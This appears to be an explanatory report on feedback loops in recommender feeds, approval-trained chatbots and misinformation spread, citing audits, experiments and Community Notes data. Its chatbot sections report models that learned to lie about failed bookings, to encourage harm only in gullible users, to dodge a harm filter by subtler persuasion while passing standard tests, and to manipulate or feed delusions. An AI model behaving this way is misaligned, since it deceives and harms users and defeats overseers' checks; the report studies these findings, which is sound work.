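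TikTok feeds narrow quickly. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran automated accounts on the mobile app. Each account searched for one topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Of the 200 videos shown to the sports betting account, 89 were about sports betting, compared with three for an account that skipped everything. The figures were 89 and 17 for cooking, and 76 and three for fitness.

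A feed can narrow without becoming more divisive. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) reports on 68 automated accounts that used TikTok for up to an hour a day, most of them for 15 days. Some accounts began with an interest in both cooking and a contentious subject. Videos on those interests soon made up about 70% of their feeds, but nearly all of these were about cooking. Other accounts began with only the contentious subject, though they also watched any cooking videos that came up. The eight interested in American politics saw 5,117 political videos between them. The equivalent totals were 735 for the flat-earth theory, 126 for vaccines and six for climate change, and cooking videos eventually dominated the feeds in all three cases.

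Popularity does not fully explain the difference, because hashtags about vaccines were roughly as popular as those about American politics. The political accounts mostly saw videos from their own side, and the mix did not drift towards either side over time. This looks like a filter bubble. The researchers recorded each video's topic and stance but not how extreme it was, so their audit cannot confirm or rule out a rabbit hole.

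According to *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), an earlier study of data donated by 347 TikTok users found that engagement quickly narrowed what they saw, and that follows and likes led to more uniform feeds. However, people with narrow interests may also follow and like a narrower range of content, which could explain some of the uniformity.

### Recommendation or choice on YouTube

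Studies of YouTube disagree more. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) cites one that found a filter bubble, especially for right-leaning users. It also cites a study of 800 political channels that found the recommendations favoured mainstream and neutral content. Liu and colleagues know of only one study that tested whether recommended videos become more extreme as an account keeps following the recommendations, and it found a slight increase.

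A test account shows what YouTube recommends, but not what a person would have watched without those recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using the browsing records of a representative panel of 87,988 Americans. For each history they chose, four automated accounts first watched the same 60 videos as the real person. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three picked from the recommendations, each by a different rule. The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the person had, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos.

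This is strong evidence that YouTube's recommendations, at least since the company changed them in 2019, have not been pushing most people towards extremes. It is weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because the method treats the difference between what a person watched and what the recommendations offered as that person's own preference, and earlier recommendations may have helped to form that preference. By the eleventh round of the cooking example, the user would look for recipes unprompted, and the method would treat the taste as entirely the user's own.

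Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to different recommendations. They built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments in which 8,883 participants watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three, participants chose each video from four recommendations. For some people, three of the four shared the slant of the video they had just watched, and for others two did. The more slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their opinions. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a sequence of increasingly extreme videos, and the effect on their opinions was again minimal.

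*Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, from the University of Pennsylvania, reports that participants watched for an average of 23 minutes. That is not long to change anyone's mind about gun control, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot rule out slower effects or effects on a small, vulnerable group. The experiments also looked mainly for changes in political attitudes. A person can come to want more videos about guns without changing their view of gun control, and that is enough to keep a feedback loop going.

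### Why test accounts and real users give different answers

An automated account follows one topic far more consistently than a person does. It watches every video on that topic, skips everything else, and receives no links from friends. The accounts used by Pecher and colleagues liked and bookmarked each relevant video, which gave TikTok unusually clear signals. The researchers add that TikTok may treat new accounts differently, for example by showing them a wider range of videos while it learns what they like. Test accounts are therefore good for showing how a system responds to a given pattern of behaviour, but they cannot show how many people behave that way.

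Studies of real users capture ordinary behaviour, but the effects of the system are hard to separate from those of personal choice. People's own choices can also narrow what they see. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an audit of Twitter in which simulated users who ignored suggestions about whom to follow built more uniform networks than those who accepted them. Averages can hide the people most at risk. Histories dominated by far-right videos made up just over 1% of those that Hosseinmardi and colleagues sampled, so the researchers had to select such viewers deliberately.

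Some studies may disagree simply because they were done at different times. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated several earlier audits and found that the results had changed significantly. The researchers had to keep rewriting their code during the project because the platform kept changing.

These studies provide good evidence that feeds become narrower, but only weak evidence that recommendations radicalise large numbers of people. Whether years of use change what people want remains largely unknown, because most audits and experiments are too short to detect such a change.

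### Controls and resets

Users have some power to interrupt the loop. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by copying one account's viewing history into several new accounts and then using each one differently. For accounts with a history of watching cooking videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos if the account kept watching them, 16% if it skipped them, and 4.75% if it marked them "Not Interested", which was about the same as for an account with no history. In later runs on all three topics tested, marking videos "Not Interested" worked better than skipping them in ten of 15 cases and about as well in the rest.

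Many users nevertheless complain that the button does not work. Kaplan and colleagues think their results and these complaints can both be true, since real people are less persistent than the accounts in their study, and a large reduction may still leave more of a topic than someone can bear. The button is also hard to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video.

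The effect of rejecting a topic may not last either. After rejecting a topic for 200 videos, some accounts began to watch it again. Among those that had only skipped it, 11 out of 15 then saw significantly more of the topic than matching accounts that kept skipping. Among those that had used the button, five out of 15 did. This helps someone who has rediscovered cooking, but for someone trying to give up gambling, a single evening's lapse could bring the betting videos back.

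Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested how YouTube's recommendations changed when an account switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90. The homepage changed more slowly for accounts with longer far-right histories. Clearing the watch history appeared to remove the old recommendations. TikTok also lets users refresh their feeds, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test that feature.

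Designers can also try to keep a feed balanced without any effort from the user. One method, calibration, usually means matching the mix of recommendations to the mix of a person's past interests. In a simulation based on 40,000 news articles, *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) found that a form of calibration slowed polarisation but didn't stop it. The cooking and football feeds suggest one reason why. Both were calibrated in this sense, since each matched the clicks before it, but they still drifted.

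A reset deals with that problem by deleting the past clicks, but it cannot restore the user's earlier tastes. If the second user in the example reset the feed to an even split after ten rounds, they would still click on 15% of cooking posts and 7% of football posts. Cooking would fill 68% of the feed after one more round and over 80% after two.

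## How chatbots trained on approval reinforce a user's beliefs

A chatbot writes each reply for the person reading it, so it can agree with almost anything that person says, whereas a feed can only choose among existing posts. How readily a chatbot agrees depends largely on its training. Its agreement can make the user more confident, which can lead the chatbot to agree more strongly in its next reply.

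### How a rating becomes a habit

A company first trains a language model on a vast amount of text and then on examples of good replies. Next, it uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely. According to OpenAI, the score combines several reward signals, which reflect whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Companies learn what people like from paid raters, who compare replies, or from users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

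Suppose a user describes a plan to leave a steady job and open a café. One reply calls the plan brave and offers to help choose a name. Another points out that the rent would use up most of the café's revenue. If users tend to rate replies like the first even slightly higher, training makes encouragement more likely for everyone who uses the model, including people with worse plans. This can happen even if none of the users wants flattery.

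Whether the café succeeds would be a better guide to which reply was good, but that may take a year to become clear, and the company will probably never find out. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a credit-assignment problem. The outcomes that matter come late and are hard to trace to any one reply, so training follows the ratings, which are immediate and plentiful. Their paper argues for a different kind of chatbot and reports no new experiment, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o fits the argument well.

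### What went wrong with GPT-4o

The sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the problem worse.

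Giving more weight to thumbs-up ratings could make training favour flattery, even if the signals themselves and users' fondness for flattery stay the same. Suppose, hypothetically, that the primary signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the chance of a thumbs-up is 0.5 for the candid reply and 0.7 for the flattering one. If the thumbs-up signal has half the weight of the primary one, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 1.05 to 0.95. If it has twice the weight, the flattering reply scores higher, by 2.0 to 1.8.

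The lack of a sycophancy test was only one reason why OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The model generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Staff who tried the model by hand had not been told to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between paired replies, and patterns of use. Since the same kind of rating had helped to train the model, a good result in the test was partly a sign that the training had worked, and was little evidence that the model's advice was sound.

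Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, because of problems it had seen. It then restored the previous version of the model, which took about a day. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B test results were good.

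This account comes from OpenAI itself, which calls its diagnosis early. OpenAI does not give the weights of the signals or the results of retraining the model without each change, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data. It also says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Training on a few gullible users

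Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of taking training on user ratings much further. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the model towards those the simulated users had rated especially well and away from those rated especially badly.

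Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, the model began to encourage violence, theft or drug use when users wanted to hear that these were acceptable. In political conversations, it agreed with even the most extreme opinions. Another model was supposed to book tickets with a tool that always failed, but users could not see this. The model got bad ratings when it reported the error, so it began telling users that the booking had succeeded.

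At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would welcome an honest answer. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, of whom as few as 2% were gameable. Background information suggested that the gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in the gameable users and gave everyone else suitable advice. It could target the gameable users just as well using other differences between the groups, without being told that anyone was gullible.

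The other 98% of users offered little protection because the model could tell the two groups apart. It got the highest total rating by giving each group what that group rewarded. Feedback from paid raters is a little safer than feedback from users, who reveal a good deal about themselves as they talk. The model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only the kinds of flattery that work on raters in general.

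The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of it. Using a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training helped in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about its failures and began talking users out of their trips, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. A company would find this harder to notice than a missing ticket. In therapy and politics, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

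Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity would not have caught much of this. Scores often barely changed after training, and there was no difference when 2% of users were gameable. Adding the safety examples improved the scores without making the therapy model much safer, so a company relying on the scores could have been falsely reassured.

Williams and colleagues also let trained models write out their reasoning in a scratchpad that the user could not see. The models almost never recognised that encouraging drug use was harmful. They reasoned that the harmful reply was good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). They had not trained the scratchpad reasoning directly, so rewarding the replies was enough to distort it. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a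 model arrives at an answer, which makes it poor evidence of an intention to manipulate.

It is uncertain how much of this would happen with real users. The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, and they concede that one of their four settings, in which users sought advice about trying something harmful, was unrealistic. Meta's training on heart emojis, which used real people's reactions, had much milder effects. The simulations are most useful as a warning about safeguards, because they show that a filter and a set of standard tests can both fail while most users see nothing wrong.

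### Models with and without instructions to manipulate

A chatbot can manipulate users because of its training or because an operator tells it to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares the effects of operator instructions that ask for manipulation with those that only set a goal. The 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India considered a question about public policy, investment or health supplements. About a third read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given the hidden goal of moving them towards one answer. The researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and not to deceive people or invent misinformation in the other half.

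An automated judge searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model not told to do so.

The manipulative version was often no more influential than the other. On public policy, both versions changed people's opinions more than the cards did, and there was no significant difference between the two. On investment, the instructions to manipulate made people more likely to become surer of a view they already held, but no more likely to switch sides or stake their bonus. The main exception was health, where only the manipulative version persuaded more people to switch sides than the cards did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, perhaps because people noticed them.

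A count of manipulative tactics is therefore a poor measure of a chatbot's influence on people. The 8.8% figure is also not the rate for an ordinary chatbot, because even the model without instructions to manipulate was trying to persuade. Measuring the ordinary rate would require a third group of conversations in which the model had no aim of its own.

### Advice after a quarrel

A sycophantic chatbot can affect a person's judgement simply by taking their side, even if it has no hidden aim. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens and what effects it has. They gave 11 models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or proposed 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from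 r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effect of such replies. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. Afterwards, everyone rated, on scales from one to seven, how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the average rating in the sycophantic group minus the average in the other group.

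| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's supposed author | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, but a half-point effect after one short conversation is still notable. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. In these messages, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. One possible reason is that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or address their point of view.

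People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic chatbot. After the live chats, they rated the quality of its replies 9% higher and their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher. Many described it as objective or fair. Those who thought their adviser was more objective were also more affected by its support, which is worrying if people turn to chatbots for an impartial opinion.

The design included no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite, and flattery may have contributed less than the table suggests. In the live chats, nobody had judged who was really at fault, so some participants who came away feeling more in the right may have been correct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, explain that they deliberately asked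 about ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts.

The "dependence" in the paper's title is a prediction. The experiments measured trust and willingness to return immediately after one session, but did not follow people to see whether they came to rely on the chatbot more or apologise less. Still, people's preference for flattery is enough to explain why training on their ratings would encourage chatbots to flatter them.

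### How agreement can build a false belief

The effects of a chatbot's agreement can accumulate over a long conversation. Researchers use the term "delusional spiral" for a series of exchanges in which a user becomes dangerously confident of something outlandish. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) begins with the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant who started using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. He had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut himself off from his family.

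To test whether careless thinking explains such episodes, Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence but gets all of it from a chatbot. The user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe, and starts out undecided. In each round, the user voices an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. The chatbot then looks at two facts and reports one. In the simulations the claim is true, and each fact has a 60% chance of supporting it and a 40% chance of contradicting it.

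An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, inventing a fact if necessary. The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each misleading fact multiplies the odds on the false belief by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If misleading facts outnumber accurate ones by n, the odds are:

false : true = 1.5ⁿ : 1

A spiral counts as catastrophic once the user is 99% sure of the falsehood, which takes 12 more misleading facts than accurate ones. With an impartial chatbot this almost never happens within 100 rounds, because the user receives accurate facts more often. A chatbot that is always sycophantic removes that protection. After one misleading fact, the user is 60% confident of the falsehood and so has a 60% chance of voicing it next time, which brings another misleading fact. After three in a row, both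 figures are 77%. In the simulations, half of these users became certain of the falsehood and half of the truth, depending on how the first few rounds had gone. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% of its replies caused significantly more catastrophic spirals than an impartial one.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts made spirals rarer but did not prevent them. If the user voices the false belief, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two facts supports it, and a sycophantic chatbot will choose one that does. If the user voices the true belief, the chatbot passes on a misleading fact only when both facts are misleading, which happens 16% of the time. For an undecided user these chances average 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But once a run of misleading facts has made the user 77% sure of the falsehood, the chance that the next fact misleads is 53%, and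 from there the chatbot's statements tend to strengthen the false belief even though they are all true.

The paper then considers a user who has been warned that the chatbot may be sycophantic and who tries to estimate how sycophantic it is from its replies. The warning greatly reduced the number of spirals. It worked best against extremely sycophantic chatbots, which were easy to detect, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, spirals remained more common than with an impartial chatbot. For warned users, a chatbot restricted to true facts was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because flattery is harder to detect when it consists of selected truths.

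The model shows that a spiral does not require stupidity or lies, but it explains less about how an outlandish belief begins. The simulated user starts out 50% confident, but few people think there is a 50% chance that they live in a false universe. Someone who started at 0.1% would need a surplus of 29 misleading facts to become 99% sure, and would hardly ever voice the belief, so the chatbot would rarely have a chance to support it. Real people also have friends, newspapers and other sources of evidence, at least until they withdraw from them as Torres did.

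### Evidence from real conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat histories of 19 people who had harmful experiences with chatbots. Many of them came from a support group, and journalists had already reported on some of the cases. The histories contained 391,562 messages, so the researchers used a language model to label them and checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in about 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. About one in three disclosures of violent thoughts drew encouragement from the chatbot.

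Conversations tended to continue for much longer after expressions of romantic interest or friendship. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to express it. The 80% figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison group, because the same flattering phrases may be nearly as common in harmless conversations about holidays or homework.

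Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the order of messages in chat logs from 19 users to investigate who was influencing whom. They labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, then estimated how much each such message raised the chance that later ones would do the same. Including the chatbots' messages significantly improved predictions of what users wrote next, which would not have happened if the chatbots had merely echoed their users.

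A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but faded more slowly, and was the larger of the two after about two turns. The most important influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. In about a quarter of its replies, this made the odds of endorsing a delusion at least seven times higher. Sycophancy may start a spiral that continues because the chatbot stays consistent with its earlier messages. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

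This is better evidence of a feedback loop than an anecdote, but it does not prove causation. Something outside the conversation, such as several nights without sleep, could have affected what a user wrote over many turns. The labels were also imperfect, and even human raters agreed only moderately about which messages were delusional. An experiment could settle the question, but researchers would have to try to make people delusional.

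### How common delusions are

None of this evidence shows how common these harms are. According to Chandra and colleagues, the Human Line Project, which runs the support group, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling, and people had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Moore and colleagues mention a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. These reports show that the problem exists and can be grave, but they come from people who sought help or came to a doctor's attention, so they leave out anyone who had a similar experience and told nobody.

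Nor do they show how many of these people would have become delusional anyway. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million in April 2025. Among so many users, many will develop delusions for unrelated reasons, and some will discuss them with a chatbot. Radio and television have also supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. To find out whether chatbots add to the total, researchers would have to compare the rate of new delusions among users with the rate among similar people who do not use them. Even a very small added risk would matter at this scale, since one extra case for every 100,000 weekly users would mean 5,000 people.

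### Which remedies have worked

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3, so their 49% figure does not describe the chatbots of late 2026. Developers could use it as a baseline by giving newer models the same requests for advice. An improvement would be encouraging, but the experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that developers should separately check how a model treats its most suggestible users.

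OpenAI said that restoring the earlier GPT-4o removed the worst of the flattery, but a company can do this only when it has a better version to return to. Simpler measures have done poorly. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a neutral, machine-like tone did not reduce the influence of sycophantic replies. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it affected their judgement as much as a reply they believed a person had written. Warnings helped the perfectly rational users in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, but Torres continued to spiral after he came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him.

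Changing what training rewards would deal with the problem closer to its source. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. If the company measures satisfaction by how often people come back, it may go on rewarding flattery, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to the chatbot that had flattered them.

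Anderson and colleagues want companies to look for signs of lasting benefit, such as less regret or progress towards a user's own goals. They propose that every provider offer an optional mode trained on these measures, in which users could ask the chatbot to act as a coach and challenge them. Making it optional avoids imposing somebody else's idea of a good life, but the people who most enjoy being agreed with may be the least likely to switch it on. Companies also have a commercial reason to hesitate. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when ChatGPT was too flattering and again when it became cold.

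## When information spreads faster than people can check it

A post can reach most of its audience within hours, especially if the ranking system gives weight to shares. Checking a claim usually takes longer, because somebody has to notice it, look for evidence, write a correction and get it to the people who saw the original. Banks, health agencies and election offices also need time to decide how to respond. If a post reaches most of its audience before people and institutions can check it, discuss it and act, it can do harm that nobody intended, since people often share false rumours because they believe them.

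### A rumour and its correction

A cascade is a chain of sharing in which each person who passes an item on prompts others to do so. Suppose one person posts a false rumour, and everyone who shares it prompts an average of r others to share it within the next ten minutes. After n of these ten-minute steps, the number of people who have shared it is:

total = 1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ = (rⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(r − 1)

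If r is 1.5 and a correction stops all sharing after two hours, or 12 steps, about 387 people will have shared the rumour. A platform could reduce this number by helping people correct the rumour sooner. It could also add friction, meaning a deliberate delay, prompt or limit that slows sharing.

| Average number each sharer prompts | Correction after two hours | Correction after one hour |
|---|---|---|
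| 1.5 | 387 | 32 |
| 1.2, with friction | 48 | 13 |

If friction means that each person's sharing reaches 20% fewer new people, the total falls by 87%, because the reduction compounds at every step. Halving the delay before a correction cuts the total slightly more here, but only if somebody notices the rumour. Friction affects every item, including the many that nobody checks. If it brought r below 1, the cascade would die out without a correction. With r at 0.9, the cascade would reach ten people on average.

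Real cascades slow down as they run out of new people to reach, and they rarely spread at a constant rate for two hours. Averages also hide wide variation. Most cascades die early and a few grow very large, according to *Characterizing Information Propagation in Social Media with Branching Processes*. If the number of people each sharer prompts to share varied randomly around an average of 1.5 (following a Poisson distribution), 42% of rumours would die out on their own.

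The example also overstates the effect of corrections, which seldom stop all sharing. If the correction after two hours only halved r, to 0.75, another 389 people would share the rumour before it died out.

### Why early popularity grows

The example treats r as a fixed property of the rumour, but people are also influenced by what others have already chosen. Early popularity can therefore lead to more popularity, a process called cumulative advantage.

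*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this with a website, MusicLab, where 14,341 participants could download songs by little-known bands. Some participants chose without knowing what others had downloaded. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight parallel "worlds" with the same 48 songs, where participants could see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts began at zero, so a song's success could differ between worlds only through chance and the influence of earlier choices.

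Social influence made the successful songs more successful and the unsuccessful ones less so. It also made success harder to predict. One song, "Lockdown", came first in one world and 40th in another. Both effects were greater when the researchers strengthened the influence by listing the songs in order of popularity. Lerman concludes from the experiment that quality predicted popularity poorly, which goes a little further than the original paper. The best songs, as judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others.

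Downloading a free song is different from believing a rumour, but if rumours behave at all like the songs, fact-checkers cannot tell in advance which of thousands of doubtful posts will take off. They lose time because they have to wait until a post is already popular.

### Whether false news travels faster

The idea that lies spread faster than the truth owes much to a 2018 paper by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, *The spread of true and false news online*. They traced about 126,000 cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, all concerning claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false claim, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts that posted them. False claims also differed more from what users had recently seen, so novelty may be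 part of the explanation. The researchers make no claim about the intent of those who spread them.

Later work has narrowed the conclusions these results support. *A Kernel of Truth* (2020) points out that the data include only rumours that fact-checkers thought worth investigating, so they would leave out an ordinary true report that nobody doubts.

In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the cascades from the original paper. That paper had found that false claims travelled through longer chains of people, which suggested that platforms might recognise a falsehood by its pattern of spread. But when Juul and Ugander compared true and false stories that had reached the same number of people, say 100, the patterns were indistinguishable (Stanford News, 2021). The main difference was that false stories were more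 infectious (a higher r in the example). A limit on long chains of sharing would therefore catch more false stories than true ones, as Facebook found, but it would also catch any true story that was equally infectious.

In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook During the U.S. 2020 Election*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) examined about a billion posts and found that misinformation spread more slowly than other content. It depended on a small number of active users and long chains of resharing, while other content mostly went straight from popular pages to their followers.

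False news does not always spread faster than true news, but a false story can still do harm if it spreads faster than its correction.

### How late corrections arrive

X publishes data from Community Notes, its bridging-based system in which volunteers write and rate notes on misleading posts, so researchers can closely measure how long corrections take. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) examined the system's first four years and found that only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever had one displayed, with an average delay of 26 hours. Writing more notes does not guarantee that raters will agree on one. Donald Trump's post of his police mugshot attracted 90 proposed notes, and none had qualified for display when the paper was written.

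For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that ordinary users typically posted the first reply disputing a misleading post after only six minutes. So somebody often knows early that a post is wrong, and most of the delay comes from producing a correction that people on both sides trust and every reader can see. Replies are not guaranteed to be trusted or seen in this way, and they may be wrong themselves.

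In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023, of which X displayed notes on 6,757. They compared each post that had a note with a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never qualified for display. They chose the weights so that the average had the same views, likes and reposts as the post until its note appeared. After that, posts with notes gained 46.1% fewer reposts than the comparison posts. Over the posts' whole lives, the reduction was only 11.6%, because so much of the sharing happened before the notes appeared.

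| Delay before the note appeared | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Notes added up to almost two days after a post kept most of their power to discourage sharing, but the later a note appeared, the less sharing was left to prevent. The notes that took longest to appear may have revived old posts, which then received more views and replies than expected. Posts that get notes quickly may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure, so the delay may not explain the whole pattern.

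*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out an apparent contradiction in other research. One team estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61%, but later found that Community Notes had no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both results could be right. A note can sharply reduce sharing of one post while the programme makes little difference overall, because most misleading posts get a note too late or not at all.

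### Faster writers, the same raters

To speed up the writing of notes, X has allowed AI systems to propose them since September 2025. Its own team reports the results in Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86%. X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026, and it was first 60% of the time on posts where it competed with other writers.

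People still rate the notes, which takes hours. In a field test of a different AI writer, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that successful AI notes took a median of 7.4 hours to qualify, compared with 5.9 hours for human-written notes. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, concludes that choosing between notes is now the main bottleneck. X displayed only 91,670 of the 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026.

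Part of the delay is built into X's main formula, which is cautious about notes with few ratings. In simplified form, a note with k ratings gets the score:

score = average support × k/(k + 9)

Average support here means how helpful raters found the note, adjusted for their generosity and political leanings. The score must reach 0.40, so a note with average support of 0.6 needs 18 ratings, and one with 0.5 needs 36. Many notes never receive that many. Among the older notes that Laprevotte identified as having enough average support but too few ratings, 44% received no more ratings from established raters after their first day.

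Laprevotte proposes displaying a note as soon as the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for five notes that X has already displayed, provided the note could withstand one more hostile rating. In a replay of X's data, this rule displayed notes a median of 0.9 hours earlier and added 35,945 that X had not displayed. But some of X's delay makes its notes more reliable. A random sample of users found the extra notes a little less helpful than X's usual ones (86% of their ratings were favourable, compared with 91%). The rule would also make manipulation easier in one respect, since five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes displayed, up from 4%.

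### When the news is true

A correction can undo some of the harm from a falsehood. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report that Barack Obama had been injured in an explosion. Stocks lost $130 billion in value, but they recovered within minutes once people learned the report was false. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank ten years later was harder to stop, because the alarming news about it was largely true.

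Silicon Valley Bank served many technology start-ups. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and needed to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of its deposits, and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that morning. By comparison, customers of Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, took about ten days to withdraw $17 billion.

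Speed matters in a bank run because a bank cannot turn all its assets into cash in a day. Most of the money at Silicon Valley Bank was above the limit for deposit insurance, so even customers who thought the bank was sound had reason to withdraw their money if they expected others to. Each warning therefore made the bank more likely to fail. With more time, it might have found a buyer or borrowed enough to pay everyone who wanted to leave.

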